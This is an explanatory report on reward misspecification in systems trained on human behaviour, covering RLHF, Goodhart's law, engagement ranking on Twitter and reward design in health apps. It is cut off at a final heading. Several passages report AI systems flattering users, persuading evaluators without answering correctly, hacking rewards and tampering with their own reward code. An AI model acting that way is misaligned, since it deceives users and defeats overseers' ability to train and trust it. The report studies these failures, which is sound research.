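# Reward misspecification when AI systems learn from human behaviour

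## How human behaviour becomes a reward

Many AI systems learn from records of what people do. The developers of a coding assistant can log which suggestions programmers accept, and a chatbot company can count thumbs-up clicks and return visits. A behavioural signal is a recorded human action used as training feedback. Behavioural signals cost little to collect and come from the product's own users. However, they are an imperfect measure of what benefits those users, because people can click on, accept or return to things that do them no good.

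Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward, which is the number that training pushes a system to increase, and the goal its designers had in mind. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt must make sure that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Van Roy (2025) quotes this warning in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, alongside the story of King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold and so turned his food and his daughter to gold.

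### Policies, rewards and proxies

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. What it adjusts is its policy, the rule for choosing what to do or say in each situation. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, notes that a policy can name one action for each situation or give every possible action a probability. Chatbots are of the probabilistic sort. The situation is the user's prompt x, the action is the response y, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability of giving that response to that prompt. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

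E[r(x, y)],

where the average runs over the prompts that come in and the responses that the policy produces. The user's interests appear nowhere in this expression except through r.

The reward function r is easy to write for chess. Van Roy's version gives 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a useful answer or a healthier life, so designers instead reward something they can measure, called a proxy.

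Suppose a health-coaching app suggests one of two activities to a user each day. Its developers give it a reward of 1 if the user does the activity and 0 if not (all numbers in this example are invented). The proxy is compliance, because the app is rewarded when the user follows its suggestion, whether or not the activity benefits them.

| Suggestion | How often users follow it | Benefit when they do | Average compliance reward | Expected benefit |
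|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute stretch | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 20-minute walk | 40% | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

The user follows the suggestion to stretch with probability 0.90 and the suggestion to walk with probability 0.40. The expected benefit of a suggestion, which is the chance that the user follows it multiplied by what it is worth to them, is 0.9 for the stretch and 4.0 for the walk. If the coach suggests the walk on a fraction q of days and the stretch on the rest, its average reward is 0.9 − 0.5q, while the user's average benefit is 0.9 + 3.1q. Training raises the reward by reducing q to zero, where the user's benefit is lowest.

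Measuring compliance still made sense, because a suggestion helps only if someone follows it. The expected benefit of a suggestion is the follow rate multiplied by the average benefit when it is followed. The developers left out the second factor, and they could not have noticed this from their data, because their dashboard shows a 90% follow rate and every stretch did its user a little good.

Economists call the wider pattern Goodhart's law. A measure tends to stop tracking the goal it stands for once somebody optimises it, and this can happen in several distinct ways. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, stated the law half as a joke in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975. He had noticed that when a central bank chose a measure of the money supply to steer by, that measure usually stopped behaving as it had before. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia,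 which hosted the conference, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law.

### Reward models and RLHF

The coach's reward is a simple tally, but a chatbot's every response is a new piece of text, so developers need a way to score responses that no person has seen. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that asking people during training would cost far too much, because training samples responses in massive numbers. Developers therefore train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human feedback to predict how a person would score an output. Training a policy against such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

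Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Third, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the responses that scored well.

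The people in the middle step usually compare responses rather than write them. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, explains that most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, particularly for qualities such as tone or politeness that have no single correct form. However, a comparison gives only relative information. Lambert notes that the chosen answer may well be wrong and only has to be less wrong than the other.

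Because a reward model is only an estimate, developers rarely let the policy chase its score freely. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a reference model, typically the language model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, a training cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the reference model, and τ sets how heavily it counts. Without it, the policy may drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

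RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. This keeps human error in judging answers from affecting the reward on those tasks. No program can check whether a reply was kind, clear or good for the person who read it, so rewards for those qualities still depend on fallible human judgement.

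### Paid raters and ordinary users

Paid raters are one of two different groups whose feedback is used to train reward models. They work under contract through a data company and follow written instructions on what makes a response better. Lambert describes a smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers tend to reduce this to which response is better. Developers choose the questions, and every item gets an answer, but the raters do not experience the consequences of the advice they judge. They also tend to favour long answers, flattering ones, and responses that open well, and the instructions may never mention these biases. Lambert considers it an open question whether raters apply the instructions or their own values.

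Users live with the advice they receive, but most never set out to judge it. Some products ask them to, with a thumbs-up button or a choice between two responses, and companies differ in whether they train on this feedback or only use it to compare models. (OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model began flattering users.) Other users show what they think of a response in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts such messages into praise and four types of complaint, and its subtitle describes them as "noisy as a learning signal".

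Most of what users leave behind is less deliberate still. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study clicks, copies and skips, which a company can gather without interrupting anybody. They write the observed signal as a product:

Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user likes the response and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is inclined to react to that kind of response and 0 if not. The log records a copy, Y = 1, only when both are 1. The absence of a copy, Y = 0, is much harder to interpret. The user may have disliked the response but been willing to copy a better one, liked it but had no reason to copy anything, or disliked it and been unwilling to copy even a better one.

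How readily users react also depends on the type of response. Wang and colleagues observe that people copy good factual answers but hardly ever copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Suppose that 80% of users like each kind, and that satisfied users copy 50% of factual answers and 5% of conversational replies. The logged copy rates would then be 40% and 4%. A developer who treats every uncopied response as disliked will wrongly conclude that users like factual answers ten times as often as conversational replies.

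User signals can still hold information that the text lacks. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tested mouse movements and gaze as predictors of users' preferences. Reward models given only the query and the responses reached an accuracy of about 0.55 regardless of size, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two responses. Mouse and gaze features carried far more weight in the predictions than response length, which often matters most in standard reward models. These results show that behaviour can reveal which response a user preferred, but they do not show whether the user was better off for it.

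### Four points where error enters

Designers train and deploy a policy based on human behaviour in four steps. They choose a behavioural signal, infer people's interests from it, optimise a policy for those inferred interests, and release the policy to people whose behaviour it then affects. Errors can enter at each step, and care at one step does not make up for mistakes at another.

The coach's developers chose the wrong signal. They recorded whether users followed a suggestion, but not the results of following it. They could have asked users every Sunday how they felt, or recorded resting heart rate after three months, though that signal is slower and has many other causes.

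Inference is harder to see because it depends on a human model, an assumed relation between what a person wants and what they do. If people do what is best for them, the 90% and the 40% imply that the stretch is the better suggestion. But a user may skip the walk because of rain or a late meeting and still wish they had gone. Van Roy describes a subtler confusion, between what people value for itself and what they value as a means to something else. In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Viewers are likely to prefer clips that show progress towards the key. The method relied on the assumption that they were judging only what happened within each clip, so the learned reward favoured climbing the ladder for its own sake, and the trained policy climbed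 to the top and stopped there.

Optimisation can turn a small error of this sort into a very large one. Van Roy's notes contain a model with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a halfway state worth −1, and a prize. The system can reach the prize only through the halfway state, and it returns to waiting after each prize. If the prize is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, a policy that keeps cycling through the states earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers know that the halfway state leads to the prize and so score it at 5 instead of −1, an error of 6 points on a scale that runs to 100. Under this mistaken reward, cycling earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the halfway state earns 5. The optimal policy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible in the model.

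A reward can also look sound right up to the moment of optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into two parts,

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is some feature that happened to go along with approval in the data, and α is the share of the reward that is on target. If s and q rise and fall together in the data, r predicts approval well. Training then moves the policy towards outputs with a high r, and after release some of these may have a great deal of s and very little q. The paper includes a small example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate although the reward had seemed predictive in training. Something similar could happen to the coach. Among the suggestions that a human nurse might make, the ones that people follow may well be the good ones, but training does not confine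 the coach to what a nurse would suggest.

The remaining source of error is the policy's influence on the people who score it. A coach can raise its follow rate by nagging, or by making users feel guilty until they tap "done". It can also raise the rate without pressure. Users who have heard only about stretches for a year may lose the habit of walking, after which the data will favour stretches even more. Chatbots can influence their evaluators through persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. *AI Safety 101* calls inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward "reward tampering", and distinguishes it from "reward hacking", which is scoring well on the reward in ways its designers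 did not intend.

### When the reward is right and the system still fails

A system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which coincided with collecting the coin throughout training but not afterwards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from cases where the specification is incorrect. In goal misgeneralisation, the specification is compatible with several goals on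 the training data, and the system learns one that nobody intended.

Suppose the coach's developers replace compliance with the true benefit, measured perfectly, and train the coach over one mild spring. It learns to suggest the walk, and in January it suggests the walk to a user who has a bad hip and lives on an icy street. The developers can tell this failure from the earlier one by working out what reward the bad suggestion would earn. The daily stretch earned a high compliance reward, so the reward was at fault. The icy walk would earn a low reward, so the reward is fine and the training was too narrow. More winter data could fix the narrow training, but it would not fix a reward that counts only compliance.

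Both failures can occur in one system, and one can lead to the other. The Google DeepMind paper cites an experiment in which AI systems trained in environments that rewarded telling users what they wanted to hear later occasionally tampered with the code that computed their reward. Reward models make the two failures even harder to distinguish. A reward model fitted to careful, accurate judgements can still misjudge responses unlike any that people have rated. The reward model has then failed to generalise, and the policy training against it receives a wrong reward. A reward model can therefore be accurate when training starts and misspecified by the end, because the policy has moved on to kinds of responses that nobody rated.

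## Choosing what to reward

The coaching app's developers rewarded compliance because they could count it. To choose a better reward, they first have to decide what it should stand for. People disagree about what a person's interests are, and different accounts of those interests can lead a system to give the same user different advice.

### Four accounts of a person's interests

Suppose one of the coach's users, Maria, does the stretch nearly every time and usually skips the walk. When the app asks about her goals, she says she wants to train for a ten-kilometre run. She does not yet know that her knee is worn, and if she did, she would take up swimming instead. Of all the activities on offer, a daily brisk walk would lower her blood pressure the most.

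If Maria's choices determine what is good for her, the coach should suggest the stretch. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for preferences inferred from choices, and social media companies rely on them to rank posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's ranking algorithm of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

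If only Maria's stated preference (what she says she wants) counts, the coach should help her train for the run. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, note that researchers use stated preferences as a proxy for what people would choose after careful consideration. The two can still differ. Maria's answer is sincere, but it would change if she saw a scan of her knee.

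An informed or reflective preference is what Maria would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them over. On this account the coach should suggest swimming. Nobody can observe such a preference directly, so a developer has to estimate it from what people say and do. It may also differ from what is best for her. For example, Maria might learn everything about her knee and still run because she promised her sister. Kim and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes what a person would desire if rational and informed from what is in the person's interest.

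Finally, a developer can base the reward on outcomes such as blood pressure, debt or exam results. The coach should then suggest the walk. However, someone has to choose the outcome, and if the developer measured knee pain instead of blood pressure, the coach would give Maria different advice.

These accounts are easier to combine than they look, because a developer can use one to define people's interests and another as evidence of what those interests are. For example, a doctor who cares only about a patient's blood pressure still learns something when the patient keeps skipping a recommended walk.

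### How far to trust behaviour

The best argument for trusting behaviour starts from users' knowledge of their own situation. Maria knows that it is raining and that she slept badly, and the coach knows neither. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else. He thought that outsiders who interfere in somebody's private affairs will probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place.

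People also have to give something up to act on a preference, such as an evening to watch a documentary, whereas stating a preference in a survey takes no effort. Survey respondents get tired, give answers that sound good and misjudge their own routines. In Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users, participants failed attention checks in 296 of 2,026 completed surveys, about one in seven. Kim and colleagues also point out that users cannot rate every item they come across, and that their ratings of a few items are hard to extend to the rest.

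Another objection is paternalism. A coach that stops offering the stretch to a woman who keeps choosing it has replaced her view of her life with its developer's view. The objection is more serious when the developer is a company with millions of users and a commercial interest in what they do.

Critics reply that people often choose things they would not endorse, usually citing temptation, ignorance and habit as reasons. Kim and colleagues studied temptation among Americans aged 18 to 24, who often engaged with low-quality news posts although they said they wanted high-quality ones. Psychologists often explain such gaps by distinguishing fast, automatic decisions from slower, reflective ones. The study had only 20 participants, and the researchers had screened out people who showed no gap, so it can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

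Ignorance matters because people choose before they know how things will turn out. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give the example of a user who crosses town in heavy traffic to try a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing they had gone to a nearby café. The log records the recommendation as a success. Habit is even harder to detect, because a person who opens an app every morning out of routine leaves the same record as someone who gets something from it.

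This is a reason to give some choices less weight, especially those that people make in a hurry or whose drawbacks appear much later. It doesn't mean that the developers know Maria's life better than she does. Somebody's choice of a song they know and will hear seconds later is good evidence, while their choice of a pension plan is much weaker evidence.

Another problem with the charge of paternalism is that a system which follows behaviour does not leave the decisions to its users. Somebody at Twitter had to decide that two minutes of lingering should count as interest, and a user who stares at an infuriating tweet has not asked for more of them. If Maria tells the coach that she wants to run and it then suggests a jog instead of a stretch, it follows her plan rather than her impulse, which is a much milder intervention than deciding for her that she ought to swim.

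A recommender can also keep quiet. Uğurel and Yabe write the value of an outing as

U = V − C + ε,

where V is the enjoyment of the activity, C is the cost of getting there in time and money, and ε covers everything the system cannot see. They propose two rules for when to speak. Under one, the system makes a recommendation only if the probability that U is at least zero exceeds some threshold. Under the other, it makes one only if the user's expected regret is small, where regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the recommended one. Suppose the restaurant offers an enjoyment of 8 at a travel cost of 5, and the café offers 6 at a cost of 1. The restaurant leaves the user 3 better off than staying at home, so it passes the first rule. The café would have left them 5 better off, so the regret is 2, and a strict version of the second rule would block the restaurant.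 Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on simulated travellers. With real ones, a system would still need an estimate of V, and it would probably have to get this from behaviour or surveys.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences of any kind as the target. They argue that people form preferences from richer values and reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out. Some values may also have no common scale, in which case no single number can represent them all. And expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead meet normative standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

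The natural comparison for the coach is a good physiotherapist, who asks what the client wants to achieve, warns her about the knee, and accepts her decision if she chooses to run anyway. This seems a better answer to the paternalism problem than either obeying Maria's taps or overruling them. To train the coach this way, though, the developers would have to turn "warns about the knee" and "accepts her decision" into numerical measures, which would be proxies too.

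### Comparing the signals

Whichever account developers prefer, the behavioural signals they can use differ in how plentiful they are, how quickly they arrive, what they reveal, and how easily a system can raise them without helping anyone. The entries below are generalisations and may not hold for every product.

| Signal | Availability | Delay | Link to the user's interests | How a system can game it |
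|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Almost every session | Seconds | The item looked worth opening | Misleading titles |
| Time spent | Almost every session | Minutes | The item held attention, for good or bad reasons | Padding, autoplay, provocation |
| Acceptances | Every suggestion | Seconds | The suggestion looked usable at the time | Trivial suggestions, or faults that surface later |
| Ratings | Only from users who bother | Seconds to minutes | The user's own verdict, usually before the consequences | Flattery, or asking at a happy moment |
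| Return visits | Every user, but few data points each | Days to weeks | The user expects some value, or has a habit | Streaks, notifications |
| Adherence to advice | Needs sensors or self-reports | Hours to months | Strong if the advice is good | Easier advice, nagging |

The signals that arrive fastest mostly record first impressions. A programmer accepts a block of code before running it, and a reader clicks on an article before reading it. Return visits come after the user has some experience of the product, so some researchers use them to estimate whether recommendations match people's considered preferences. But a return visit reflects everything that happened since the last one, so it is hard to tell which recommendation led to it.

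Ratings have the advantage that users are at least trying to judge, but they are scarce and come from an unrepresentative group. Training on them also rewards whatever makes people feel good at that moment, which is a concern with the heart reactions that Meta used to train a chatbot.

Developers can make a fast signal harder to game by pairing it with a slower one. For example, a company that rewards accepted code can check whether the code is still in the codebase a week later. Developers can then use statistical tests to help judge whether the fast signal is a reasonable substitute for the slow one.

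### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X), who each installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each user, and covered the screen while it worked so that nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets.

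Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about partisanship and hostility. The study collected 1,730 usable sets of answers, some from people who took part more than once. Comparing the two sets of tweets controls for the user's choice of whom to follow. If angry tweets were common only because people follow angry accounts, they would be equally common in both sets.

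The table shows the effects of the ranking algorithm relative to the chronological list. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' answers to each question varied.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Authors' hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
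| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

So users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. The gap was modest. Asked whether they wanted to see the political tweets, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), users gave an average of about 0.47 in the engagement timeline and 0.52 in the chronological one, so most people wanted to see most of them. But experiments inside Twitter had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. For political content, time spent therefore favored the algorithm, while stated preferences favored the chronological timeline.

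The engagement timeline made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to reduce those three negative emotions, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. The result suggests that testing for return visits does not by itself protect users from content that upsets them.

The researchers also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1, 0 or −1 by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement timeline, and more happiness. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed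 about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and avoided the increase in one-sided content.

This simulation was exploratory and drew on a very small pool of tweets, about half of them supplied by the engagement algorithm. A real platform could find polite tweets from the other side that were missing here. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. I expect the finding about political opponents to hold in some form, because it follows from something people openly say they prefer. A quick survey can't show whether they would still prefer it after reflection.

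### How counting choices can lose value

Engagement can diverge from users' interests even without temptation or error. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) shows this with a model in which users always pick the option they value most. In each round, a platform shows a user two items, and the user takes one or leaves. Each item is either popular or niche. A popular item has a base value of V for every user, and leaving has a base value of 0. A small fraction p of users value a niche item at (1 − p)/p and the rest value it at −1, so its average value across users is zero. Random noise, representing mood and circumstance, is then added to the value of every option.

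If the two items on offer have base values V₁ and V₂, the chance that the user picks one of them is

(e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂),

and the average value of the user's best option is

ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂).

The platform sees only whether the user picked something, which is its measure of engagement. Suppose that popular items are worth 1 and that one user in a hundred is a niche enthusiast, for whom a niche item is worth 99. The formulas then give these results for a single round:

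| Items shown | Other users: chance of a pick | Other users: value | Enthusiasts: chance of a pick | Enthusiasts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 1.86 | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | 76% | 1.41 | Almost 100% | About 99 |

Averaged over everyone, the mixed pair lowers engagement from 84% to 76% and raises value from 1.86 to 2.38. Enthusiasts already pick something 84% of the time when they see two popular items, so a niche item can add at most 16 percentage points to their engagement, and each pick counts the same whether it is worth 1 or 99. If enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement never shows a niche item, as Besbes and colleagues prove, and a platform that follows this policy never finds out who the enthusiasts are.

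One proposed policy starts by showing one popular item and one niche item, and keeps estimating the probability that the user is an enthusiast. If the estimate drops below its starting value, the platform switches to two popular items. In the example, about 91% of ordinary users pass over the niche item the first time, and the platform then stops showing it to them. Most of the loss from experimenting therefore comes in the first round or two, while enthusiasts benefit for as long as they stay.

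How this works out depends on how much the platform cares about the future. The discount factor δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, so a platform with δ = 0 cares only about the present. For very rare enthusiasts and popular items worth 1, the proposed policy compares with the engagement-maximising one as follows:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
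| Change in engagement | −10.6% | −1.2% | −0.12% | −0.011% |
| Change in user value | +29.3% | +51.1% | +53.4% | +53.7% |

The size of these gains comes from the assumption that a few people care enormously about niche items. Nearly all the added value goes to those people, and everyone else does slightly worse at the start. The 53% figure is only as credible as the comparison between one person's 99 and other people's small losses. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a wider range of tastes, without giving the platform those tastes in advance. Where strong niche tastes were rare, they again found large gains in value for small losses in engagement. The model leaves out boredom and changing tastes.

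The result is useful because the better policy never measures value. It uses the same record of choices as the engagement maximiser, but it offers people a wider range of options before inferring their preferences, because choices can only reveal a preference for something the user has had the chance to choose.

### Adherence as a reward in digital health

Health apps can use adherence as a reward signal, which means measuring whether people follow a recommended treatment or routine. Adherence seems closer to people's interests than clicks are, because following sound advice should benefit the patient. But it is still a form of compliance, so its value as a reward depends on which advice the system tracks.

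Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, is an example of careful reward design. The app works with an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day a learning algorithm decides whether to send the user a prompt. The 2022 registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, makes brushing the primary aim and engagement with the app a secondary one, though the designers could have rewarded the algorithm when users opened the app.

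Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session as

Q = min(B − P, 180),

where B is the time spent brushing in seconds and P is the number of seconds with too much pressure. The cap at 180 stops the algorithm from gaining anything by encouraging very long sessions, although it still rewards up to a minute more than the two minutes that dentists recommend.

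Rewarding Q alone would have given the algorithm little incentive ever to withhold a prompt. The team expected a prompt to help the next brushing session or, at worst, have no effect on it. They expected the harm to come later, as users grew annoyed or stopped noticing the prompts. Their algorithm was a contextual bandit, which chooses the action with the best immediate reward in the current situation and ignores how that action affects later situations. An algorithm that plans ahead could in principle learn about the delayed harm, but the team expected too little data for that, with noisy measurements and only 140 decisions per person.

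They therefore gave the algorithm a different reward, R = Q − C, in which C is a cost for sending a prompt:

C = ξ₁ (if recent brushing > 111 and recent prompts > 0.5) + ξ₂ (if recent prompts > 0.8).

"Recent brushing" is a weighted average of Q over the past week, and "recent prompts" is a similar average of how often the app sent a prompt. The first penalty applies to people who already brush well and have received prompts about half the time, since they probably need fewer reminders and tire of them sooner. The second applies to anyone who has received prompts about 80% of the time. Both penalties apply only when the app sends a prompt. If ξ₁ were 10, for example, the algorithm would not send someone in the first group a prompt that was predicted to add only six seconds.

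The team used simulated users to set the sizes of the penalties, but still judged the algorithm by Q. They deliberately trained it on a reward that differed from their goal. When a learner cannot account for the later effects of its actions, rewarding a well-chosen substitute may advance the goal more than rewarding the goal directly.

### What the Oralytics trial found

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, who took part for 70 days each. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used data from 72 participants to examine whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. For each of 16 situations, they reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated trial where prompts had no advantage in that situation. If the algorithm's estimates in the real trial looked like those from the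 simulations, it had probably learned nothing about that situation.

The algorithm had learned that a prompt was worth sending in the evening to someone who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds on average, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned not to send one in the morning to someone who was brushing for about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. In a third situation, the algorithm seemed to have learned that a prompt helped, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

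These estimates are of the reward, which includes an allowance for delayed effects, so they do not isolate a prompt's effect on brushing. Trella and colleagues also left the trial's pre-specified main analysis for separate work. Their results give evidence about when prompts seemed useful, but do not establish whether prompts improved brushing overall.

A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a timing problem that no cost term could have fixed. The app timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that participants had reported at the start. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which the app sent a prompt and the participant also brushed, the participant brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, brushing followed an average of 2.2 hours later. The algorithm could decide whether to send a prompt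 but not when, so even a perfect reward would have left nearly half of these prompts too late for the brushing they were meant to improve.

This result also gives some support for using behaviour rather than surveys. Gullapalli and colleagues found that predicting the time from each person's recent brushing placed prompts consistently better than using the times people had given. Participants' answers were a poor guide even though people had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about when they brush their teeth.

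### Separating adherence, engagement and health

Adherence can improve, even when it is measured well, without producing the expected benefit. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reported on a randomised trial in which parents received text messages about their children's teeth. Over 24 months, the odds that a child met toothbrushing guidelines were 1.77 times as high as in a comparison group that received other messages. But the messages had no effect on the trial's primary outcome, the growth of tooth decay. A system that rewarded brushing would still have counted them as a success. Two years may have been too short to see an effect on decay, or the increase in brushing may have been too small.

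The follow-up to the Oralytics trial again measures adherence. Its primary outcome is the change in how often and how long people brush over 19 weeks, according to the listing on Veeva, a clinical trials site. This is a reasonable choice for a short trial because decay develops slowly, but evidence linking brushing to dental health has to come from elsewhere.

Other researchers have begun to model the steps between a prompt and better health separately. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, give each patient a changing capacity to engage with treatment, x, which follows the rule

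next x = a·x + b (if the app recommends the treatment) + c (if the patient follows it) + noise.

The higher x is, the more likely the patient is to follow the next recommendation. The number a sets how long capacity lasts, b is the burden of being asked, and c is the effect of doing the treatment, which may tire patients or build a habit. Suppose a patient starts at x = 0, with a 50% chance of following a recommendation, and that b is −0.5 and c is 0.3. Without noise, a patient who follows today's recommendation has a 45% chance of following tomorrow's, and one who ignores it has a 38% chance. A system whose goal is for the patient to be healthy in a year may therefore do better to ask for less today.

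Pulick and colleagues tested a planning algorithm on synthetic patients modelled on data from a trial about sitting less at work. In the worst cases, its losses were two to three times lower than those of the next best method. For some types of patient, simpler methods that ignore the future did well enough. They assume that the app can observe a patient's capacity, for instance through daily check-ins, but check-ins bring back the errors of self-report.

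In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose a different reward for ADAPT, a physical activity trial due to start in autumn 2026. Their algorithm will decide twice a day, six days a week, whether to suggest activity. Its reward is a weekly survey score for how participants feel about being active, because people who enjoy activity tend to keep it up. The design models the benefits and burdens of a suggestion separately. A suggestion may lead someone to move more and look forward to moving, which should raise the next week's score. It may also make the app seem less useful, in which case people open it less, stop wearing the tracker or skip surveys, and the score falls one week later than any benefit would appear.

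This slower reward provides less data. Over 36 weeks, there will be up to 432 decisions for each participant but at most 36 weekly scores, some of which will be missing. The algorithm has to fill the gaps with estimates from step counts and other daily measurements. The score is also a proxy, so an algorithm could raise it by suggesting only short, pleasant strolls, which people might enjoy for years without getting much fitter.

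## Turning behaviour into a reward model

After choosing a signal, developers must turn records of it into a reward for outputs that nobody has reacted to yet. The method depends on the form of the records. A choice between two responses requires different mathematics from a heart reaction to a single message or a month of somebody's browsing. Each method also assumes some relation between what people do and what they want.

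### Learning from comparisons

When people choose between two options, developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The model gives every option a score r, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often a person prefers one option to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

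Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

To build such a model for a chatbot, Liu, Shi and Sun explain, developers often take a trained language model, remove its output layer and add one that produces a single number. They also need a large set of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one somebody preferred. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the training loss is

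−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss. If the model gives the preferred response only a 10% chance of winning, the loss is 2.30, and training makes a large correction that raises that response's score relative to the other's. If the model already gives it a 95% chance, the loss is 0.05 and the correction is slight.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula cannot represent ties or circular preferences, and that it gives a response the same score whatever the alternative was. The formula also combines every quality into one number. To score a response that is safe but unhelpful, the reward model has to trade safety against helpfulness, even if none of the people who supplied the comparisons considered that trade-off.

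### The same formula, opposite rewards

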